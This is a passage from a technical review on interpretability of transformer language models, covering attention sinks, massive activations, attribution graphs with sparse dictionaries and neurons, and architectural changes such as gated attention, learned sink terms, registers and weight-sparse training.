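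In the four-feature example, the new selection removes 4 units of one feature's direction and adds 4.1 units of another's, although the model's own activation may hardly have moved. The SAE's reconstruction error normally changes too and cancels the excess, but Li's test kept the old error, so the excess remained. The margin graph is therefore useful for predicting which features will switch on or off, but the effect on the output is better measured by running the intervention. This is also a faster way to get the activations. For 48 interventions on a data-centre GPU, the margin graph took 3.5 times as long as exact recomputation.

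Near-ties at the cutoff also help explain why graphs differ between training seeds. Li rewrote the graph of one SAE pair in terms of the features of another pair trained with a different seed. This recovered 85% of the graph using all of the second pair's features, but only 47% using just its active ones. Adding the 10% of inactive features closest to the cutoff made up 73% of the difference.

Hubs could make this worse. On tokens with massive activations, features that help reconstruct PC1 can fill nearly all the active slots in a TopK SAE, and zeroing one of them frees a slot for a feature that would otherwise be inactive.

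The cross-layer transcoders in *Circuit Tracing* give each feature its own threshold. A feature's activation can still jump at its threshold, but one feature's score doesn't decide whether another is active. Circuit-tracer now also supports TopK transcoders, so the problem could affect graphs people build today, though Li tested SAEs, not transcoders. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) sets a single limit on the number of active features across all layers. With 360 active features per token, its replacement score was 0.04 higher than with a separate limit for each layer. The drawback may be that features in different layers now compete to be active too.

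### Adding attention to the graph

Anthropic's first attempts to include attention showed how information moves but not why. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained multi-token transcoders, whose features move between positions along weighted combinations of a layer's existing attention patterns. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the transcoders needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. This suggests that heads often perform a computation together, so switching one off at a sink may interrupt only part of it. They also added SAE features for attention outputs to attribution graphs, but this helped less than they expected because the new features were often easy to predict from the existing ones.

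Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain the attention scores themselves. The score that a query at position $t$ gives to position $s$ is a product of the two residual streams. If each stream is a sum of feature directions $d_i$ with activations $a_i$, the score splits into pairs:

$$S_{ts}=\sum_{i,j}a_i^{(t)}a_j^{(s)}\;d_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,d_j+\text{bias and error terms},$$

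where $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key weights. They also record how much of each edge passes through each head. To avoid having to follow chains of heads, they build these graphs from residual-stream SAEs at every layer instead of transcoders, so the steps through MLPs are no longer linear.

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads matched features for names, particularly names of aunts and uncles. Removing the aunt-and-uncle feature from the "Sally" token's keys in 3% to 10% of the model's heads made the model predict other aunts' names instead of repeating "Sally". Freezing the attention of the remaining heads reduced the number of heads needed for this effect by more than half. Other heads evidently compensate when some stop attending, which an experiment with frozen attention would not reveal.

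Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that explaining one position's score doesn't explain the attention pattern, because positions, including the sink, compete for attention. In the earlier example, a feature switched the head on by raising the score for "Sally" from 2 to 8 while the sink's score was 6. A different feature could have the same effect by lowering the sink's score from 12 to 6 while the score for "Sally" stayed at 8. The list of feature pairs for "Sally" would be the same with or without that second feature.

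The softmax offers a way around this, since

$$\log\frac{A_{ts}}{A_{t1}}=S_{ts}-S_{t1}.$$

If the sink is the first token, the analyst can subtract its score from that of "Sally" and decompose the difference, which exactly determines how the head divides its attention between the two. The sink's key is nearly constant, so its score reduces to roughly one number for each active query feature. These numbers give a short list of the features that push the head towards the sink or away from it. A tool that discards the first position would have to keep that position's key to allow this analysis.

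The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University includes attention in the graph in another way. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes their complete replacement models, which use transcoders for the MLPs and sparse attention modules, called Lorsa, for the attention layers. Each active Lorsa feature is a node, and the analyst can see which query and key features made it attend from one position to another. The tool is available for Qwen3-1.7B. Its Lorsa dictionaries appear to use TopK with 64 active features, so their nodes could also have the shared-cutoff problem.

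### Reducing the number of connections

A graph is easier to read if the model or dictionary has fewer connections. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compares attribution graphs for ordinary GPT-2 with graphs for a version trained further to make its attention sparse. Across ten pruned graphs, the sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of the attribution. In one comparison, the sparse model needed five heads and the ordinary model more than forty. These results describe the retrained model, whose circuits may differ from those of the original.

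Changing only the dictionary avoids that problem. Ameisen and colleagues mention work on training dictionaries so that both the features and their interactions are sparse. However, a penalty on connections might reduce a hub's degree by splitting it into several features with fewer edges each, so a lower edge count alone would not prove that the hub had gone. To find out, the analyst would need to change all of those features together.

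In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) limit a different kind of connection, between transcoder features and the model's own neurons. They trained transcoders in which each feature is a sparse combination of those neurons, with little loss of accuracy. These features are easier to check because the analyst can intervene on a few real neurons instead of on a direction that exists only in the dictionary.

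The analyst must separately choose how sparse to make the dictionary. Lindsey and colleagues found that the best graphs of a given size came from starting with transcoders that had about five to ten times as many active features as the analyst wanted in the end, then pruning. Making the transcoder very sparse from the start leaves more of the computation in error nodes.

### Circuits made of neurons

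The sparsity assumption can hold without learned features, even though individual neurons often respond to unrelated things. Arora and colleagues built circuits for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, some from neurons and others from SAE features. The neuron circuits were about as sparse as the SAE circuits and needed no extra training. They also had no error nodes, because neurons are part of the model and so introduce no approximation error.

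Earlier comparisons treated the channels of the MLP's output as the "neurons". Using the activations inside the MLP instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The nonlinearity acts on each of those activations separately, whereas every output channel mixes thousands of them. Relevance patching closed most of the remaining gap with SAEs, though it still misses neurons that work by changing attention.

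Shabalin and Piotrowski offer a reason why neurons do so well. In 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, many features were nearly copies of single neurons, with both the encoder and decoder closely aligned to that neuron. These "neuron features" were a minority of each dictionary but accounted for about half of all feature activations in late layers. For all but one transcoder, they also made up at least 40% of the attribution graph nodes in the last third of the layers.

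Neuron features are also the most reproducible part of the dictionary. In the smallest of five dictionaries for one layer of Gemma 3 4B, about 94% of neuron features reappeared when training started from another seed, and they made up 78% of all reappearing features. In the largest dictionary, which has a million features, that share was only 48%, so wide dictionaries find some stable structure beyond single neurons.

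Neurons do worse than transcoders on some measures. Ameisen and colleagues found that a model restricted to its most active neurons did worse than transcoders on all their metrics. Shabalin and Piotrowski reproduced this for Gemma 3 4B. After they trained a single linear correction to each MLP's output, the neurons predicted the model's outputs better than transcoders did, but still reconstructed the MLP less accurately. Attribution graphs made of neurons also had lower replacement scores than graphs made with Google's Gemma Scope transcoders. Neurons missed very specific concepts too. For common two-word phrases, the chosen transcoder feature was active on the right phrase 76% of the time, while the chosen neuron almost never was. Analysts may still need transcoders in early layers, where fewer features match neurons.

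These results support one part of the sparsity assumption, that few components suffice, and show that it doesn't depend on a learned dictionary. They are weaker evidence that connections are sparse, because a neuron in the circuit can still have connections to thousands of others that this task doesn't use. The count of about 200 neurons for subject–verb agreement leaves out constant hubs, because the test keeps them at their average values. The count also depends on the choice of nodes, and differs a hundredfold between MLP activations and MLP outputs.

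## Changing the model so that it has fewer hubs

Patching, dictionaries and attribution graphs work around the hubs in an existing model. Developers can also change the architecture or training so that fewer hubs form. They have mostly done this to improve accuracy, stabilise training, or make quantisation (storing numbers at lower precision) easier, so when a change is shown to make hubs rarer, there is seldom evidence that it also makes circuits easier to read.

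### Gates on attention output

A no-op sink lets a head add almost nothing to the residual stream even though its attention weights must sum to one. A gate does the same job directly. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply each head's output $o_t$ by learned factors between 0 and 1:

$$o'_t=o_t\odot\sigma(W_g x_t),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

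where $x_t$ is the normalised input to the attention block at the same position. When the factors are near zero, the head adds almost nothing, wherever it attends.

Each version of the language model has 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of them active per token, and was trained on 400 billion tokens. For each version, the table gives the average attention to the first token, the average across layers of each layer's largest activation, and the perplexity.

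| Gate | Attention to first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 |
| One per output channel of each head | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 |
| One per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.79 |
| Same gates for all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.80 |
| On the value vectors instead | 29.7% | 125 | 5.82 |
| Learned, but the same for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.92 |
| One per output channel, never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.90 |

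The gate that can't fall below 0.5 leaves the sink almost intact, which is good evidence that sinks form because heads need a way to switch off. This gate still lowers perplexity, so part of the accuracy gain comes from something other than removing sinks. A gate on the value vectors depends on the token that receives attention, not the token that attends, so it can't switch a head off for a single query. The value gate removes most of the massive activations but leaves much of the sink.

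Sun and colleagues found similar results in their 7-billion-parameter models. Adding a gate for each channel cut the sink ratio from 46.0% to 4.5% and the largest activation from 3,818 to 202, while perplexity was 10.0, compared with 10.1 without the gates. Their sink ratio isn't limited to the first token, so the drop doesn't reflect sinks moving to the second or third. The ratio was still 41.1% with gates that depended only on a token's position and 31.1% with gates that depended only on its embedding.

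For circuit analysis, gates solve only part of the problem. They make the shared token less important, but gradient estimates work as badly for a closed gate as for a saturated softmax. If a patch raises a gate's input from −5 to 0, the gate opens from 0.007 to 0.5, but the gradient predicts a rise of only 0.033, about a fifteenth of the actual rise. An attribution graph would also have to freeze the gates, so it would not show why a head was on.

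### Learned sink terms

Another option is to give the softmax somewhere to put attention that isn't a token. If $z_{ts}$ is the attention score that position $t$ gives to position $s$, a learned sink term adds one number $b$ per head to the denominator:

$$\tilde A_{ts}=\frac{e^{z_{ts}}}{e^{b}+\sum_{r\le t}e^{z_{tr}}}.$$

OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models discard the share of attention that goes to the sink term and don't rescale the rest, so a head can attend to nothing (*Heads of Security*, 2026).

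If a head has $b=6$ and 20 tokens that each score 0, each token gets 1/423 of the attention, since $e^6\approx403$. Together they get 4.7%, and the other 95.3% isn't assigned to any token. If one token's score rises to 9, its exponential is about 8,103, and the tokens together get 8,122/8,525, or 95.3%. An ordinary softmax would give them 100% in both cases.

*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this is the same as an ordinary softmax followed by a gate. Writing $Z_t=\sum_r e^{z_{tr}}$ and dividing the numerator and denominator by $Z_t$ gives

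$$\tilde A_{ts}=A_{ts}\,\frac{Z_t}{Z_t+e^b}=A_{ts}\,\sigma(\log Z_t-b).$$

The gate opens when the tokens' scores are high enough in total. Unlike the gates of Qiu and colleagues, it has no weights of its own that read the residual stream. Whether it opens also depends on the length of the text. With 2,000 tokens that all score 0, the same $b$ would let through 83% of the attention, so the head would have to score irrelevant tokens lower to stay off.

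A sink term has no value vector, so it can replace a no-op sink but not a broadcast sink. This may be why the hubs in GPT-OSS don't disappear. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) hypothesises that the model still relies on massive activations at the BOS token because it needs something that acts as a bias. In the 20-billion-parameter version, the sink's strength rises and falls from layer to layer. The paper suggests this is because every other layer has a local attention window, so many tokens there can't attend to BOS.

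A sink term still helps an analyst. It is a parameter, so it can't be at different positions in two prompts, and no patch can replace it by accident. But the saturation error in attribution patching remains, because a sink term with $b=6$ affects the other tokens' weights exactly as a real sink token that scores 6 would.

Some designs drop the requirement that attention weights sum to one, as ReLU attention does in Ran-Milo's experiments. Gu and colleagues found no sinks in models that apply a sigmoid to each attention score separately, and weaker sinks in models that only rescale the softmax total. When they normalised the sigmoid weights, strong massive activations returned. *Softpick* (2025) proposes a rectified softmax that adds no parameters and is meant to prevent both sinks and massive activations.

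### Normalisation and head size

In the training experiments of Sun and colleagues, a second RMSNorm made the largest activation about seven times smaller but hardly affected sinks. With it, each block computes

$$x_{i+1}=x_i+\mathrm{RMSNorm}\big(F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x_i))\big).$$

Each block now adds a vector of length $\sqrt d$, ignoring learned scales. With 4,096 channels, no block can add more than 64 to any channel, whereas one MLP in Llama 2 7B adds more than 2,000. Several blocks would have to add to the same channel to produce even a moderately large value.

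Dictionaries should be easier to train on such a model. If the variance of ordinary tokens stays the same, an outlier 7.3 times smaller contributes 54 times less variance. A PC1 share of 97% would then fall to about 37%. This is a rough, untested estimate, and it doesn't apply to attention, where an analyst would still find saturated heads.

Smaller heads reduce both kinds of hub but worsen perplexity. When Sun and colleagues shrank each head from 128 dimensions to 16, the sink ratio fell to 9.8% and the largest activation to 315, but perplexity rose from 10.1 to 10.8. Much of that effect came from the loss of total attention capacity. With 256 heads of 16 dimensions, which have the same total dimensions as 32 heads of 128, the sink ratio was 30.8% and perplexity was 10.4. Sun and colleagues' explanation is that a head needs enough dimensions to separate the sink's key from all the others.

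### Registers, and where the sinks go

Register tokens are learned tokens that developers append to the input and discard at the end. They carry no part of the image or text, so they can act as sinks without overwriting anything. In DINOv2 Giant, a vision transformer, Fesser and colleagues found that four registers received nearly all the attention that had previously gone to sinks at other tokens. Most of the register sinks were no-ops, but a smaller group had values of ordinary length and broadcast a shared vector, so the computation still took place, now in the registers.

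Knowing where the hub is still helps, because an analyst can check a few fixed positions instead of searching each input for outliers. But registers don't necessarily improve reconstruction of the other positions, as the dictionaries trained on DINOv2-base showed. Registers can also improve the model's representations. In a separate set of vision transformers, with three training runs per design, they raised a segmentation score from 0.438 to 0.499 and left ImageNet accuracy at about 69.3%. The evidence on moving hubs to registers comes only from vision models. In a language model, a BOS token fixed at the start of every context already serves a similar role.

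Fesser and colleagues also tested adding a gate to a model. A gate provides a way to do nothing but no new way to send the same information to every token, so they added a separate pathway that does this without any token position having to attract attention. In each layer, the pathway computes a weighted average of all tokens, transforms it into a vector $g$, and adds a gated copy of $g$ to every token.

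On the synthetic broadcast task, adding the pathway was evidently not enough to remove the sink. The model kept broadcasting through attention, and one token still received 91% of the attention in the second layer. The largest share received by any token fell to 6% only after the researchers also penalised the part of the attention update that all tokens share. Task error barely changed (0.144 against 0.140), and swapping $g$ between inputs then transferred the content of the broadcast.

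They then trained four vision transformers on ImageNet and counted the sinks in each image. A token counted as a sink if at least 90% of queries gave it at least half their attention.

| Design | No-op sinks | Broadcast sinks | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.25 | 0.09 | 60.2% |
| Gates | 0.00 | 3.80 | 61.0% |
| Shared pathway and penalty | 0.00 | 0.04 | 54.9% |
| Gates, shared pathway and penalty | 0.03 | 0.53 | 60.6% |

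Gates eliminated the no-op sinks but made broadcast sinks about forty times as common. The increase in broadcast sinks is the firmer result, because gates still raised their number from 0.02 to 1.56 when every query had to meet the threshold. Under that criterion, the unchanged model had hardly any no-op sinks for gates to remove.

This could be worse for an analyst, because a graph can leave out a no-op sink with little loss but not a broadcast sink. However, each design had only one training run, and the two with the penalty also started from a different scaling of the layers' outputs. Even the gated model had a sink in only about 1% of the 368 heads counted, far below the rates in language models. The test for a broadcast sink also uses the length of the value vector before the gate acts, so it can count a head that attends to a token with an ordinary value but then shuts its gate and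 broadcasts nothing. Some of the 3.80 sinks may be of this kind, and measuring the heads' output after the gate would show how many.

### Sparse attention after training

Two other approaches try to reduce connections directly, and both come with measurements of circuit size. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, from December 2025, starts from a finished model and trains it further so that most attention connections close. Each pair of positions gets a random on–off switch $m_{ts}$, which multiplies the usual attention weight:

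$$o_t=\sum_{s\le t}m_{ts}A_{ts}v_s,\qquad P(m_{ts}=1)=\sigma(q_t\cdot k_s).$$

Training minimises the expected number of open switches while keeping the language-modelling loss at or below a target. An automatically adjusted weight balances the two aims. It increases the pressure to close switches while the loss is below the target and reduces that pressure when the loss is above it.

| | GPT-2 | OLMo 7B |
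|---|---|---|
| Text length in training | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Loss before | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss, met within 0.01 | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Connections left open | 0.22% | 0.44% |

In a text of 64 tokens, a GPT-2 head has 2,080 possible connections, so keeping 0.22% of them leaves about five. To test whether circuits shrank too, the researchers ranked heads by activation patching and counted how many they needed to keep 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. When the model had to copy a sequence of letters, the sparse GPT-2 needed 9 heads and the original needed 61. Across the other tasks, which included indirect object identification and greater-than, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. The count for each model uses either zero or the mean as the replacement, depending on which gave the smaller circuit. Attribution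 graphs also took minutes instead of hours to compute, because a closed connection has an effect of exactly zero.

These gains in interpretability are real, but they don't show that the hubs are gone. The switch acts after the softmax, so a sink can still reduce the other tokens' weights when every connection to it is closed. In the earlier example, where the sink has a score of 6 and the other 20 tokens each have a score of 0, closing the sink's switch leaves each of those tokens with a weight of 0.0024. Lowering the sink's score to 0 would raise those weights about twentyfold. The sink would be missing from the circuit diagram but would still limit how much every open connection carries. The study reports circuit sizes but not massive activations or sink rates, so an analyst who uses such a model should measure those two as well.

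### Training with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI limited the connections in the weights themselves. They trained small GPT-2-style models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. The proportion of nonzero weights shrank gradually over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few channels, so it couldn't become a hub as measured by its weights. At most points in the network, they also kept only the largest quarter of activations.

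They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a string should end in a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they learned which nodes they could fix at their average values while keeping the task loss at 0.15. The remaining nodes formed the circuit. At the same pretraining loss, circuits in the sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense one. Fixing the circuit's nodes instead severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. Constant hubs don't affect this comparison, because fixing them at their average values leaves them unchanged in both models.

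The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and the second to copy its type. The two neurons and two attention channels at the circuit's centre have only 41 edges in the whole model. An analyst could plausibly list all of these, but could not do the same for a component with thousands of edges.

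These models still have attention sinks, which are sometimes useful. Some of the models include a learned sink term, which Gao and colleagues found made attention circuits cleaner with little effect on the loss. In a circuit that counts nested brackets, one head averages an "open bracket" signal over the text, and a later head compares the result with a strong sink. The later head stays off in flat lists because the sink takes most of its attention, but in nested lists the query is large enough to overcome the sink. The sink acts as a threshold, so a circuit diagram has to include it to explain the model's answer.

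It is unclear whether the sparse models have massive activations. Gao and colleagues report that sparser weights make the residual stream sparser too. They base this on the residual stream's kurtosis, a statistic that rises when a few values are much larger than the rest, but a massive activation would also raise kurtosis.

A follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. However, Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, for both training and use. They had trouble scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they don't expect the method to produce frontier models.

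### Choosing which model to study

The strongest results for gates are about performance and don't measure how readable the model is. Qiu and colleagues report a two-point gain on MMLU, fewer sudden jumps in the training loss, and better handling of texts longer than those in training. After they extended the context of two models to 128,000 tokens, the gated one scored 58.8 on a long-context test and the ordinary one scored 31.7. Smaller outliers also make quantisation easier.

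So far, few if any studies have measured both circuits and the change in hubs. The remark about cleaner circuits with a sink term comes closest to connecting the two. Having fewer hubs might make circuits smaller, but the reductions in circuit size come from methods that penalise or forbid connections of every kind. A fairly easy test would be to run the same circuit search on two models that differ only in their gates.

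If a deployed model already has gates or sink terms, the analyst gets any advantage they bring while still studying the model in use. Retraining a model to study it is riskier. The sparse GPT-2 has nearly the same overall loss as the original, but it uses 9 heads to copy letters, while the original uses 61. The 9 heads may be the core of the original circuit, or post-training may have moved the copying into them. To find out, the analyst has to patch the same heads in the original model and see whether they matter there too.

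Gao and colleagues built a version of this check into training. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" before every attention and MLP block that translate each model's activations into the other's. In one test, they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into a four-layer dense model. This steeply raised the dense model's probability of producing a single quotation mark where a double one was correct. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well. They call these results preliminary.

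Analysts can also use a circuit to predict a model's mistakes. Because the bracket counter averages over the whole text, its signal should fade as a list gets longer, and the sparse model does fail to close long nested lists correctly. Similarly capable dense models fail in the same way, which suggests that they may use the same mechanism, although a different one could cause the same error. For explaining a deployed model, a hub-free copy is most useful as a source of hypotheses like this one, which analysts still need to test by intervening on the deployed model.
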